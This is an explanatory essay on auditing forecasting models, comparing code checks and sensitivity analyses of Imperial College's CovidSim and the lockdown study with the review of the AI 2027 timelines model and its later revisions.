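A forecast with a well-chosen target can still be wrong because its code does not do what its developers intended. Readers cannot see such errors in the published numbers, so someone has to examine the code. Outsiders have done this in detail for two widely read models: CovidSim, which Imperial College London used for its COVID-19 projections, and the timelines model behind AI 2027. The reviewers of each model used different methods and found different kinds of fault.

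### The steps of a code check

A checker first needs the code, the input files and the settings of the published run, including the program version and the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws. Checks often fail at this stage. *CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021) describes how a journal editor requested the raw data for 41 manuscripts before sending them to reviewers. Their authors withdrew 21, and the journal rejected 19 of the other 20 after review.

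The checker then reruns the code and compares the output with the published tables and graphs. A match, called a reproduction, shows that the published numbers came from this code and these inputs rather than from a copying error, a missing file or a quirk of one person's computer. It is not evidence that the code is correct, because rerunning the code repeats any errors in it.

To verify the code, the checker has to compare it with the written description. This takes longer than reproducing the published result, and it only works if the description is precise enough for the checker to tell when the code doesn't match it.

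Finally, somebody can rebuild the model from its description, without using the original code. *Reproduction as a Means of Evaluating Policy Models* (2021) proposes this for epidemic models, although the method is a replication, despite the title. Its example is a London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine model that influenced British lockdown policy. The original divided the population into groups, such as infected people, and calculated the flows between them, while the rebuilt version simulates individuals. If both models favour the same policies, a programming bug or the choice of modelling approach is unlikely to be the reason. If they disagree, the published description may be incomplete, or one of the programs may be wrong.

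### How CovidSim became public

In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson projected up to half a million Covid-19 deaths in the United Kingdom if the government took no action. The team published its projections in a paper known as Report 9 but did not publish its code at the time.

The program grew out of a pandemic influenza model that the team published in 2005 and 2006. In an account reproduced in the forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*, John Carmack, a video game developer who helped to clean up the program, described it as a single file of 15,000 lines that the team had worked on for a decade. Microsoft, the code-hosting company GitHub and a Royal Society modelling initiative helped Imperial to rework it, and the new version became public in late April, about six weeks after Report 9. On 6 May, in *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, Jones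 (2020) asked a mailing list of software safety specialists for people able to review the code, and added that he had had little luck finding reviewers for earlier models.

*Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) reported in October that Imperial had still not released the code it used for Report 9. Outsiders could test whether the reworked program reproduced the published results, but they could not run the original program.

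Opinions of the code's quality differed. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, Carmack found that it did better in automated analysis tools than much modern code. He and others fixed some bugs, but mostly in parts of the program that Imperial's runs did not use. This is reassuring about Report 9 but less so about later work, because Imperial then extended the model to policies such as contact tracing, and simulating a new policy can use code that earlier runs did not.

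Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software engineering standards for epidemiological models*, applied a stricter test by comparing CovidSim's public code and documents with engineering standards for safety-critical software, such as car and aircraft control systems. They concluded that CovidSim did not meet those standards. They argued that funders should require standards of this kind for such models because governments had relied on the program for decisions that affected whole populations. They did not assess the epidemiology or claim that the standards should apply to epidemic models unchanged. The standards mostly concern how developers write, test and document a program. A program that fails them may still give correct results, but users have less reason to trust those results until somebody checks them.

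### Identical inputs, different outputs

The best-known complaint about CovidSim was that it could give different results from identical inputs. This was partly intentional. Chance affects how an epidemic spreads, so CovidSim uses random numbers to decide who infects whom, and runs with different seeds should produce different epidemics. Rice and colleagues found that total deaths and demand for intensive care beds varied by about 5% between runs, and the date of the peak by about five days.

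Critics of the released code also objected that results differed even when the seed was the same. One cause in the older code was the step that assigned simulated people to schools and workplaces. A simulated child could attend different schools in two runs that should have been identical, and the epidemics would then diverge. Programs that divide their work among several processor threads are prone to such problems because the threads do not always finish in the same order.

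Defenders of the model replied that its users average many runs, so a small unintended difference disappears among the intended ones. Imperial College London also reported that the reworked program always gives the same output on Linux, Mac and Windows for a given seed and number of threads.

The defence works for the headline figure, because a 5% variation in half a million deaths is 25,000, which would not have changed the conclusion that an unchecked epidemic would overwhelm hospitals. But Report 9 used a single run, where later checkers averaged ten, so averaging did not reduce the variation in the published numbers. Repeatable output also helps programmers find bugs, since they can change one line, run the program again and look for differences. If the output varies between identical runs, they can mistake a new bug that shifts deaths by 3% for random variation.

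### Eglen's certificate

The neuroscientist Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge carried out the official rerun. In 2019 he had co-founded CODECHECK, a project in which volunteers rerun the code behind scientific papers and publish a certificate of what they could reproduce. A codechecker follows the author's instructions and reports problems to the author but does not fix them. Nüst and Eglen say a check typically takes two to five hours, not counting the computer's running time. By December 2020, the project had issued 25 certificates, five of them for COVID-19 models. Nüst and Eglen state that a codechecker tests whether the code generates the claimed output, not whether it uses the right algorithm for the problem.

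Eglen reran all the simulations for Report 9 on the high-performance computer at Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics, with help from his colleague Kacper Kornet. CODECHECK (2020) published the result on 29 May as certificate 2020-010.

Eglen made two comparisons, which press coverage tended to merge. His output was identical to what Ferguson had obtained from the same reworked code. It differed from the tables in Report 9, mostly by less than 5%. The certificate gives three reasons for the differences: the reworked program had become deterministic, it used slightly different population data, and Eglen averaged ten runs.

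The reproduction therefore matches the new program exactly but the published report only approximately. The three reasons are plausible, and the 5% difference is about as large as the variation between ordinary runs. But nobody measured how much each reason contributed, because that would have required the original program and data. Ferguson also supplied the scripts that summarised the runs and the spreadsheet that turned the summaries into tables, so an error in either would have appeared in both men's results.

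The University of Cambridge noted in its announcement that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology in the model. This caveat also matters for another Imperial study from the same spring, which estimated how many deaths lockdowns and other measures had prevented in Europe. Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK Certificate 2020-011*, reproduced its results, including the estimate of about 3.1 million deaths prevented. Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* reports that researchers there and elsewhere then argued in the journal *Nature* that the model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support the published conclusions. The 3.1 million is the difference between about 3.2 million modelled deaths without the measures and about 130,000 with them. Rerunning the code can confirm that calculation, but it cannot show what would have happened in Europe without lockdowns.

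### The rerun with a higher R0

Rice and his colleagues, physicists at the University of Edinburgh, reran the same public code and then used it to study further questions. They averaged ten runs per scenario, using the random seeds from Report 9, and got essentially the same tables.

The Edinburgh team paid particular attention to a strange result, since a surprising output is often the first sign of a bug. In Report 9, closing schools on top of isolating cases, quarantining households and shielding people over 70 increased the total number of deaths. The team found that this followed from the model's assumptions. Closing schools suppressed the first wave, which left more people susceptible when the measures ended, and the later waves reached more of the elderly. The team also tested the objection that children at home would infect older relatives instead of classmates. Raising the infection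 rate at home to an extremely high level barely changed the result.

Work on the rerun also showed that the settings file for this scenario left out university closures, although Report 9 describes closing both schools and universities. Rerunning the scenario with the same file reproduces the published table, so finding such an error requires comparing the file with the text.

The finding that attracted the most attention concerned R0, the average number of people one infected person infects at the start of an epidemic. The scenarios in Report 9 used values of 2.2 and 2.4, but Rice and colleagues found that the model would have forecast the course of deaths well with a value of about 3.5. In the fourth round of infection, one initial case leads to about 33 new cases at an R0 of 2.4 and about 150 at 3.5.

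This result supports the model less strongly than it seems to. The Edinburgh team knew how the first wave had gone when it chose its value for R0, and it set the simulations to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, more than three weeks after Report 9 appeared. Rice and colleagues acknowledged that changing other parameters could also have fitted the data. They showed that the program could describe the first wave with a plausible R0, which a badly broken program probably could not, but they did not show that anyone could have known the right value in early March. They also stressed that the lack of these parameters at the time was not a failure of the model.

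The best fit implied that the first wave had infected about 10% of the population, but antibody surveys in June, which had not been used in the fitting, suggested about 5%. Rice and colleagues thought that the many deaths in care homes might explain the gap, and noted that the surveys might have missed some forms of immunity.

### Reading the AI 2027 code against its text

The AI 2027 forecasters published their code alongside their scenario in April 2025. In June, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. The code was only about 300 lines long, so one person could read all of it in their spare time. titotal compared the code with the text and the text with the graphs, and found disagreements among all three.

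The benchmarks-and-gaps method begins with a set of tasks called RE-Bench. In the code, the simulation took the date for reaching the best human score on these tasks from a range that each forecaster had entered by hand, although a reader would naturally assume that it came from the fitted curve. The fitted curve put the date between early 2026 and early 2027, with 80% probability. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

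The curve also included a guess about where AI scores would level off. The best human score was about 1.5, and the forecasters assumed a ceiling of around 2.0. They wrote that changing this ceiling made little difference, but they had only tried values above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have matched the best humans. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, it came out close to the scores AI had already reached. Lifland considered that fit meaningless because people had already scored far higher, and he was probably right. Even so, the forecast date depended on the forecasters' judgment about the ceiling, and the smooth curve obscured this.

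Another disagreement concerned the graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed time horizons curving steeply upward through past models and into 2027. The forecasters had drawn this simplified curve separately, without using either of the two methods. In it, each doubling of the time horizon took 15% less time than the one before, compared with 10% in the model. The graph placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose time horizons the forecasters said were too short to be meaningful. titotal replied that it was hard to see why GPT-3.5's eight seconds were meaningful if GPT-3's two seconds were not.

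titotal also noticed that the curve did not follow its own caption. It took about 18 months to go from 8 to 16 seconds and about 12 months to go from 16 to 30, a drop of a third instead of 15%. Months later, the forecasters found the reason. Their program had applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon, and not to each doubling of the time horizon itself. A reader with a ruler could have detected this bug without seeing any code.

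The most consequential error was in the part of the model that represents AI speeding up its own development. The simulation starts with AI making progress 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be and ends, in Lifland's version, with a factor of 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The program took the geometric mean of the two for the halfway point:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this to the gain alone, the part of the factor above 1:

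1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

At the halfway point, AI was therefore adding more than twice as much speed as he intended.

titotal found the symptom by running the calculation backwards from 2025. The program gave a speed-up of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down at the time, although Jurkovic had estimated that they had helped by 3% to 30%. titotal concluded that the equation was unjustified. The forecasters traced the problem to the code. Their text had not been precise enough to show what Lifland intended, so a checker who compared the two line by line could not have been certain that there was a bug. The best evidence for his account is that an early version of the program stored these numbers as the factor minus one.

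titotal made mistakes as well. The critique first alleged that the write-up had left out the parameter for the RE-Bench date, and titotal withdrew the charge when the forecasters pointed to the table that contained it. When the forecasters redrew titotal's backward curves, they reached a similar conclusion, but one of the curves fitted the past considerably better than titotal's version had. They attributed the difference to an error in titotal's calculation.

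Other people had used the code without noticing most of these faults. *The practical value of flawed models* describes experiments run on the simulation before the critique appeared. Its writer found the superexponential growth curve suspicious, set its probability to almost zero and ran the program again. This changes the forecast, but it does not reveal that a graph came from somewhere other than the program.

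### The authors' reply

The forecasters answered briefly in June and at length in December, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They conceded the interpolation error and apologised for the bug in the graph. They also agreed that the graph should have shown a real run of the model or been clearly labelled. Lifland had planned to replace it before publication but ran out of time. The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, under a bounty scheme for finding errors.

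They denied misrepresenting the code. On RE-Bench, they noted that the text gave reasons for departing from the fitted curve and listed a different forecast for each person, which would have been impossible if everyone had used the curve. They added a sentence saying that the curve had informed the forecasts but had not determined them. They also agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and dropped it from the model they released later that month.

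The corrections turned out to be larger than the forecasters first thought. In June, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the criticisms did not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later amended this. In the method that extends time horizons, with Lifland's parameters, fixing the interpolation alone delayed the median arrival of the superhuman coder by 9 months. With the same method and parameters, all the changes that titotal and Johnson prompted, plus a few small ones of the forecasters' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The median wait, counted from publication, almost doubled from 28 months to 55.

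AI Futures Project still defended its main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. A 30% probability is enough to support that claim, though 2027 is no longer the expected date. The forecasters also argued that titotal's strongest objection, to the superexponential curve, was mistaken, and that they should have given superexponential growth more than the 45% weight they assigned it. Reading the code cannot settle this dispute, because it is about assumptions.

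The underlying disagreement was about what a model is for. titotal argued that people should not base decisions on a model unless it has a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching data, and that this one had neither. The forecasters replied that people make decisions that depend on AI's future with or without a model. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that AI will not soon upend the profession, even if they have made no numerical forecast. The forecasters thought that combining a flawed model with judgment was better than using judgment alone.

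The forecasters also called errors of this kind normal in a young field. As an example, they said that correcting some key parameters in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model moves the median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. This is a fair defence of the people involved, but it is worrying for the field. AI 2027 attracted almost a million visitors within weeks, and titotal examined it because it was popular. Models with fewer readers may contain errors of similar size that nobody has looked for.

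### Which check finds which fault

If Eglen had checked the AI 2027 timelines code, it would probably have passed. The forecasters reran it for their reply and got slightly different results, which they attributed to random sampling. The interpolation error would have recurred in every run, so Eglen would have certified that the code reproduced a median the forecasters later judged to be more than two years too early. The graph, however, would have failed, because a codechecker works from a list of the published figures and their corresponding output files, and titotal found no trace of the graph in the public code.

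A rerun could also have exposed a fault that titotal mentioned only in a footnote. The program appeared to start its simulation from the current date, so the same code might give a different forecast on a later day. If so, it would have the defect that critics alleged in CovidSim, though the cause would be simpler and the fault easier to fix.

titotal's method would have been much harder to apply to CovidSim. The original file was about fifty times as long as the AI 2027 program, and much of it dealt with the geography of households, schools and hospitals. The mismatch over university closures suggests that a full reading would have found more. It also suggests that the settings files, which are far shorter than the program, are a good place to start.

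In both Report 9 and the AI 2027 model, the quality of the code was a poor guide to the size of the error. Report 9's code was untidy, which made it hard to inspect and reduced public trust in the team, but reworking it changed most of the published numbers by less than 5%. The choice of R0 mattered far more. The AI 2027 model's code was short and fairly readable, but a single faulty line moved the median by 9 months.

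Within weeks, deaths in Britain showed that the epidemic was growing faster than the scenarios in Report 9 assumed, but no event in 2025 could have shown that the AI 2027 program overstated the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder. When a model forecasts a distant milestone, examining its code and running it backwards may be the only ways to find such an error before people act on the forecast.

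Because policy can move faster than outside reviewers, Nüst and Eglen point to a proposal for internal replication in high-stakes research, in which members of the same team program the analysis independently before publication. This does not replace an outside check, since colleagues may share the same blind spots. But it would have helped with the interpolation error, because a second programmer working from the AI 2027 text would not have found a formula for the speed-up and would have had to ask Lifland what he meant.

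## Testing how far the answer depends on the assumptions

A program without bugs still gives a wrong forecast if its assumptions are wrong, and nobody can yet check most of the assumptions in AI forecasting models directly. Modellers can instead use sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption and measuring how far the forecast moves. If it barely moves, uncertainty about that assumption matters little. If it moves by ten years, the published date depends heavily on a choice that readers may not have noticed.

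### Varying the inputs

The simplest method is to change one input at a time while holding the rest fixed. On the AI 2027 exponential curve, the wait for a superhuman coder is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Choosing Lifland's threshold over Jurkovic's adds 28 months to the wait. The doubling time matters more. With Jurkovic's threshold, raising it from 2.5 to 9 months, the forecasters' 80% range, lengthens the wait from 25 months to 90.

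The method takes little effort and is easy to explain, but it tests only a small part of the model's behavior. Lifland's higher threshold adds 28 months only if horizons double every 4.5 months. It adds 16 months if they double every 2.5 months, and 57 if they double every 9 months. The effect of one input depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction.

To capture interactions between inputs, modellers vary all of them together. In the summer of 2020, Cornell University was deciding whether to bring students back to campus. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how the university's modellers first varied one of the most influential inputs while fixing the others. They then set a plausible range for every input and ran the model at 2,000 combinations chosen by a Latin hypercube design. This design cuts each range into as many slices as there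 are runs and uses each slice exactly once, so even a modest number of runs covers every range evenly. Finally, they fitted a linear equation to the results to estimate how strongly each input affected the number of infections.

Variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the uncertainty in the output. For an output q and an uncertain input x_i, the first-order index is

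S_i = Var( E[q | x_i] ) / Var(q)

The first-order index for an input x_i is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of x_i. To calculate it, the analyst fixes x_i at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, repeats this for each possible value of x_i, and takes the variance of those averages. The analyst then divides this by the variance of the output when every input varies. If the first-order indices add up to less than 1, interactions between inputs account for the rest.

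For example, suppose the doubling time has a mean of 5 months and a standard deviation of 2, and the number of doublings has a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 3. If the two are independent, the doubling time accounts for 72% of the variance in the wait, the number of doublings for 24%, and their interaction for 4%. Research on the doubling time would then narrow the forecast most.

These shares depend on the ranges the analyst chose. Halving the standard deviation of the doubling time cuts the doubling time's share to 42%, and the number of doublings becomes the more important input at 56%. An input that the analyst holds fixed has a share of zero, however little anyone knows about it.

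Both methods also keep the equation fixed, so varying the inputs can't show what a different equation would have given. A structural test replaces the equation, for instance by swapping a constant doubling time for one that shrinks, and refits the new version to the same data.

### Nineteen of CovidSim's 940 inputs

Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues published the most thorough sensitivity analysis of CovidSim in February 2021. They also obtained the original program behind Report 9, which Imperial had not released, and reproduced the published results exactly, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The same program gave different results on a Linux machine.

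The team's main analysis used the public version of the model, which has 940 inputs. Many of these, such as the vaccination settings, were not used in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from Imperial's modellers, the team selected 60 inputs for exploratory tests and kept the 19 that made a noticeable difference. It gave each of the 19 a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely.

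Even with 19 inputs, trying three values of each in every combination would take about 1.2 billion runs. The team instead used an adaptive method that starts with a single run at central values, tests which inputs change the output most, and concentrates further runs on those. This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

Both scenarios combined case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing, and school and university closures. Social distancing and closures started and stopped according to the weekly number of new intensive care patients. In the stricter scenario, they started at 60 patients and stopped at 15, and R0 was 2.4. In the looser one, they started at 400 and stopped at 300, and R0 was 2.6.

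Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average across Edeling's runs was almost double that, and a few runs had five or six times as many deaths. The published figure lay near the bottom of the range containing 68% of the runs. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but some runs within the 68% range got there in under 200. An official who saw only the single run would have expected over a year more to prepare than those faster runs allowed.

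Three inputs accounted for about half the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one: the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), how far social distancing reduced contacts, and how long it took to start isolating cases. The latent period mattered most in the first weeks. Interactions between inputs accounted for at most about 20% of the variance. Doctors could measure the latent period, but nobody could have measured British compliance with social distancing in March 2020 because the rules did not yet exist.

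The team also calculated how much the model amplified uncertainty. It divided each quantity's standard deviation by its mean, then averaged the results separately for inputs and outputs. In the stricter scenario, the average was 0.20 for inputs and 0.61 for outputs, a threefold increase. In the looser scenario, the increase was twofold. Comparing outputs with inputs is useful because the input ranges were partly arbitrary. A range of 20% either side of the standard value could as easily have been 15%.

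Even so, the ranges did not cover actual British deaths, which were well above the simulated ones in the stricter scenario and closer to them in the looser one. In both scenarios, simulated infections rose too slowly at the start. Edeling and his colleagues had fixed R0 and the intensive care thresholds within each scenario, so the 3,000 runs could not reveal an error in those values. The Edinburgh team's later fit put R0 at about 3.5. Edeling's team noted that Report 9 had not claimed to match deaths in the coming months, and that its main message was the need to combine several measures. But anyone who took the simulated ranges as the full uncertainty would have been badly misled.

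### Which measure gets the credit

The dispute over how many lives lockdowns saved in Europe shows how much the choice of equation can matter. It concerns the Imperial study whose estimate of 3.1 million deaths prevented Eglen had reproduced. Seth Flaxman, Samir Bhatt and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in June 2020. They worked backwards from daily deaths in eleven countries to estimate R, the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. Their equation was

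R = R0 · exp( −(a₁I₁ + a₂I₂ + …) − b·I_last )

Each I equals 1 while a measure is in force and 0 otherwise. The measures were encouraging social distancing, self-isolation, closing schools, banning public events and lockdown. Each coefficient a is the strength of one measure, which is assumed to be the same in every country. The extra coefficient b applies only to the last measure each country introduced and can vary by country. The team concluded that lockdown had cut R by 81% (range 75% to 87%) and that the other measures had done little.

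Most governments introduced all these measures within a couple of weeks, while deaths follow infections by several weeks and at varying intervals. The death figures therefore show that R fell steeply but give little information about which day it fell. Two successive cuts of 56% reduce R by the same total as a single cut of 81%, and if they came four days apart, the death curve would be almost identical to the one produced by the single cut. Statisticians say that the separate effects of the measures are not identifiable.

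Kristian Soltesz and colleagues, the Lund-led group that criticised the study in *Nature*, tested this by rerunning the original code. They focused on Sweden, the only one of the eleven countries without a lockdown. Deaths fell there too, and the last measure on Sweden's list was the ban on public events. In the fitted model, that ban cut R by 71% in Sweden and by less than 2% in the other ten countries. The extra coefficient b made this possible, and without it the model could not fit Sweden's deaths. An earlier draft of the study had attached b to lockdown instead, so it gave the model no extra flexibility for Sweden.

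The group then changed which Swedish measure they treated as the last, using defensible alternatives. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as its ban on public events. It moved older students to online teaching but kept schools for younger children open, which might or might not count as closing schools. Whichever measure came last received most of the credit for slowing the virus. Soltesz and his colleagues accepted that the measures together had slowed it, but concluded that nobody could reliably estimate their separate effects from these data. They also noted that the equation could not be used during an epidemic, because nobody knows at the time whether the latest measure will be the last.

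Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, went further and changed the equation. They used a second Imperial model, built for the United States, in which R depends on how much people move around, as recorded by Google, with some random variation from week to week. They fitted both models to the original eleven countries, then added Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal. By eye, the two models fit daily deaths about equally well, but they gave very different histories of R. In the first model, R in Britain fell from 3.39 to 0.68 when lockdown began, while in the second it had already fallen to 1.11 by that day.

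In the second model, R was below 1 at the start of lockdown in four of the ten countries that locked down, and between 1.0 and 1.3 in three more. This model also scored better on three statistical measures of fit that penalise complexity. Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown "appear grossly exaggerated". They accused Imperial's team of selective reporting, because it had both models before publishing but presented only the one more favourable to lockdown.

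Their evidence supports the charge of fragility better than the claim of exaggeration, because the second model is fragile too. Its estimate of R in Belgium when lockdown began was 4.83 with data up to 5 May but 1.43 with data up to 12 July, and the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. A better fit to deaths also does not show which model has the right causes. An R close to 1 on the first day of lockdown does not show what would have happened without lockdown. If R had stayed at 1.11, 100 cases would have become about 170 after five rounds of infection, compared with about 15 at an R of 0.68.

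The abstract of the 2021 journal version no longer included the phrase about exaggeration. It described the impacts of lockdown as "uncertain and highly model-dependent", which is close to Soltesz's conclusion.

Flaxman's team acknowledged in its original article that the other measures came too close together for their effects to be separated, but it treated lockdown as an exception. In a referee's report on Chin's paper, Imperial's researchers proposed a third model that combined movement with lockdown. Chin and colleagues added the other measures to it and found that, with data up to May, the coefficient for lockdown was between −0.23 and 4.25, a range that includes both no effect and an almost complete stop to transmission. With data up to July, the range was 0.23 to 1.43, which excludes zero.

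A range that wide shows a lack of evidence. Flaxman made this point about a different study in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on a statistics blog. The study had compared ten countries and found no clear benefit from compulsory closures beyond that of milder measures. Flaxman objected that people were treating a failure to detect an effect in noisy data as proof that there was none. Bhatt added that the study had ignored the overlapping timing of the measures, which is also the objection to his own team's work. He thought data from Europe's second lockdowns would have made the analysis much more powerful. Countries introduced those lockdowns at more varied times, and such data can separate effects that no reanalysis of the first wave could.

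The blog's author observed that a lockdown has an effect only in comparison with some alternative, so the 3.1 million figure depends on what would have happened otherwise. Flaxman's article credited those lives to all the interventions together, although Chin and colleagues describe them as credited to lockdown. Moving credit from lockdown to the ban on events would therefore leave the total roughly unchanged. But because the equation lets R fall only when a government acts, the total also includes the lives that people would have saved by being cautious without being told to. Chin and colleagues found that movement had dropped before lockdown in most of the countries. The size of the total depends on how long people would have kept that up, which neither model can be used to estimate.

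### A curve that reaches infinity

Forecasts of AI time horizons have the same weakness and rest on less data. The forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive depends heavily on whether horizons grow exponentially or superexponentially. AI 2027 described its superexponential curve only in words. titotal wrote the curve as an equation, which shows properties that are hard to see in the verbal description.

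Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the proportion by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − α), then T₀(1 − α)², and so on. Adding up the first n of them gives the total time:

t = T₀ · (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

Each doubling multiplies the horizon by two, so H = H₀ · 2ⁿ, which becomes

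H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when α is 0.1, so the horizon grows without limit as t approaches T₀/α, where the bracket reaches zero. With the published values of T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, that is 45 months after the start, around the end of 2028. For later dates, the formula gives meaningless complex numbers.

The curve reaches infinity after a time T₀/α, which does not depend on the starting horizon H₀, so the date is the same however weak AI is at the start. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, it takes just under 45 months. When a Reddit user tried this in the published program, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

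A formula can be a good approximation over a limited period even if it eventually breaks down, and the forecasters stopped using theirs once the horizon reached a threshold. The more serious problem is that the date depends heavily on α, which the original program fixed at 10% in every simulation. The formula would have reached infinity at 90 months with a value of 5%, and at 30 months with 15%. The program drew the doubling time and several other inputs at random from ranges, so its results looked like a full account of the uncertainty, much as the 19 inputs did for CovidSim. Lifland gave α its own range in an update soon afterwards.

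### Six curves through the same data

titotal then tried a different equation. One fit used the superexponential formula, with the starting horizon, the first doubling time and α all adjusted to match METR's data. This gave 9.5 minutes, about 4.6 months and 8.4%. The other used a curve whose logarithm follows a parabola, which also accelerates but never becomes infinite. It too had three adjustable numbers and began at 9.5 minutes. Through METR's eleven data points, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. By 2030, the horizon was infinite on the first and a few months on the second.

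titotal went on to draw six curves, each with an argument behind it for why it might be right, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Assumption behind the curve | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential curve with Jurkovic's values and AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
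| Exponential growth at the faster rate of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Logarithm of the horizon follows a parabola | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at about 10 hours | Never | Never |

The curves titotal published in June 2025 gave dates ranging from about a year after publication to never. titotal endorsed none of them and did not consider them equally likely. They show only how little the data ruled out, especially if a forecaster may leave out inconvenient points, such as the short horizons of the oldest models.

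Later data have ruled out the forecasts at both extremes. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is about a tenth of Jurkovic's threshold, which the best model should have passed by then according to the two fastest curves. It is also well above the 10-hour ceiling. But titotal chose that ceiling arbitrarily, and the same curve with a 100-hour ceiling would not have been ruled out. There are now three middle dates for Lifland's threshold instead of four, but they still span six years.

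### The case for superexponential growth

The AI 2027 forecasters gave several reasons for expecting growth in horizons to accelerate even without AI's help in research. The most intuitive is that a person who can manage a one-month project probably needs little extra skill for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require more. They guessed that moving from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as moving from one hour to one week. This matches their assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, since each move involves roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53.

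titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples, because examples of year-long projects are much rarer than tutorials for short tasks. At the far end, the curve takes horizons from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. titotal asked what could change so much in so short a time, when neither chips, data nor staff would grow noticeably and the model accounts for AI's help with research separately.

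The forecasters also cited METR's data, in which horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every 7 months since 2019. The data show that growth sped up once, which would also happen if it had jumped a single time to a new exponential rate. The forecasters withdrew another argument, that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, when titotal showed that it implied slower growth.

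The AI 2027 forecasters' deepest argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit to its horizon, so if such a system will exist one day, the horizon curve must reach infinity at some date. They acknowledged a flaw in this argument, which is that METR measures how often a system succeeds, not whether it beats people, and people also fail more often at longer tasks. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that the curve must bend upwards eventually. The horizon could grow exponentially for ten years and then shoot up, and the AI 2027 thresholds might fall anywhere along that curve.

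Lifland's updated version partly reflected this. It gave about a 25% chance that growth was superexponential from the start, and put most of the remaining probability on acceleration that began later, because he thought the argument for superexponential growth was stronger for longer tasks. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year ones seemed to him much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day ones. He estimated that someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted his other choices should still give a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

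Kokotajlo later measured the effect of this choice in the AI Futures Model. With his values and a superexponential curve, the forecast date for the Automated Coder was 2029. Changing only the curve to an exponential moved the date to 2034. The exponential version gave 2030 if horizons kept doubling about every four months, as they had recently. He still preferred the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but thought the recent acceleration probably came from companies rapidly expanding one kind of training, which they could not keep up for long.

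Kokotajlo's test also shows a limit of changing one assumption at a time. Someone who believes in exponential growth would probably interpret long horizons differently and so choose another threshold. Kokotajlo made this point and doubted that he should have kept his other values unchanged.

### A revision of three to five years

When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, it said that its median for full automation of coding was now three to five years later. To explain the change, the modellers ran the old and new models once each, with every input set to Lifland's median. The old horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 assuming superexponential growth, and in September 2028 assuming exponential growth. The new model predicted one in December 2031.

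The larger of the two gaps is about five years. About two of those years came from modeling a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had implicitly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find, and had overestimated the help that intermediate systems would give, partly because of the interpolation bug. About one year came from slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff. Another year came from counting the computing power needed for experiments, which the old model had left out. The last year came from updated inputs, mostly for the growth of horizons, with 0.6 years due to 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected.

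New measurements therefore accounted for little more than a tenth of the revision. The rest came from the same people thinking harder about the same problem. The earlier forecast's ranges covered only uncertainty about the model's inputs, and the model's structure was replaced within a year. The revision suggests that uncertainty about the structure was roughly three years at least, when the forecast itself looked only two or three years ahead. The new model is more careful, but its structure could also be replaced.

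### Adjusting a model's answer by judgment

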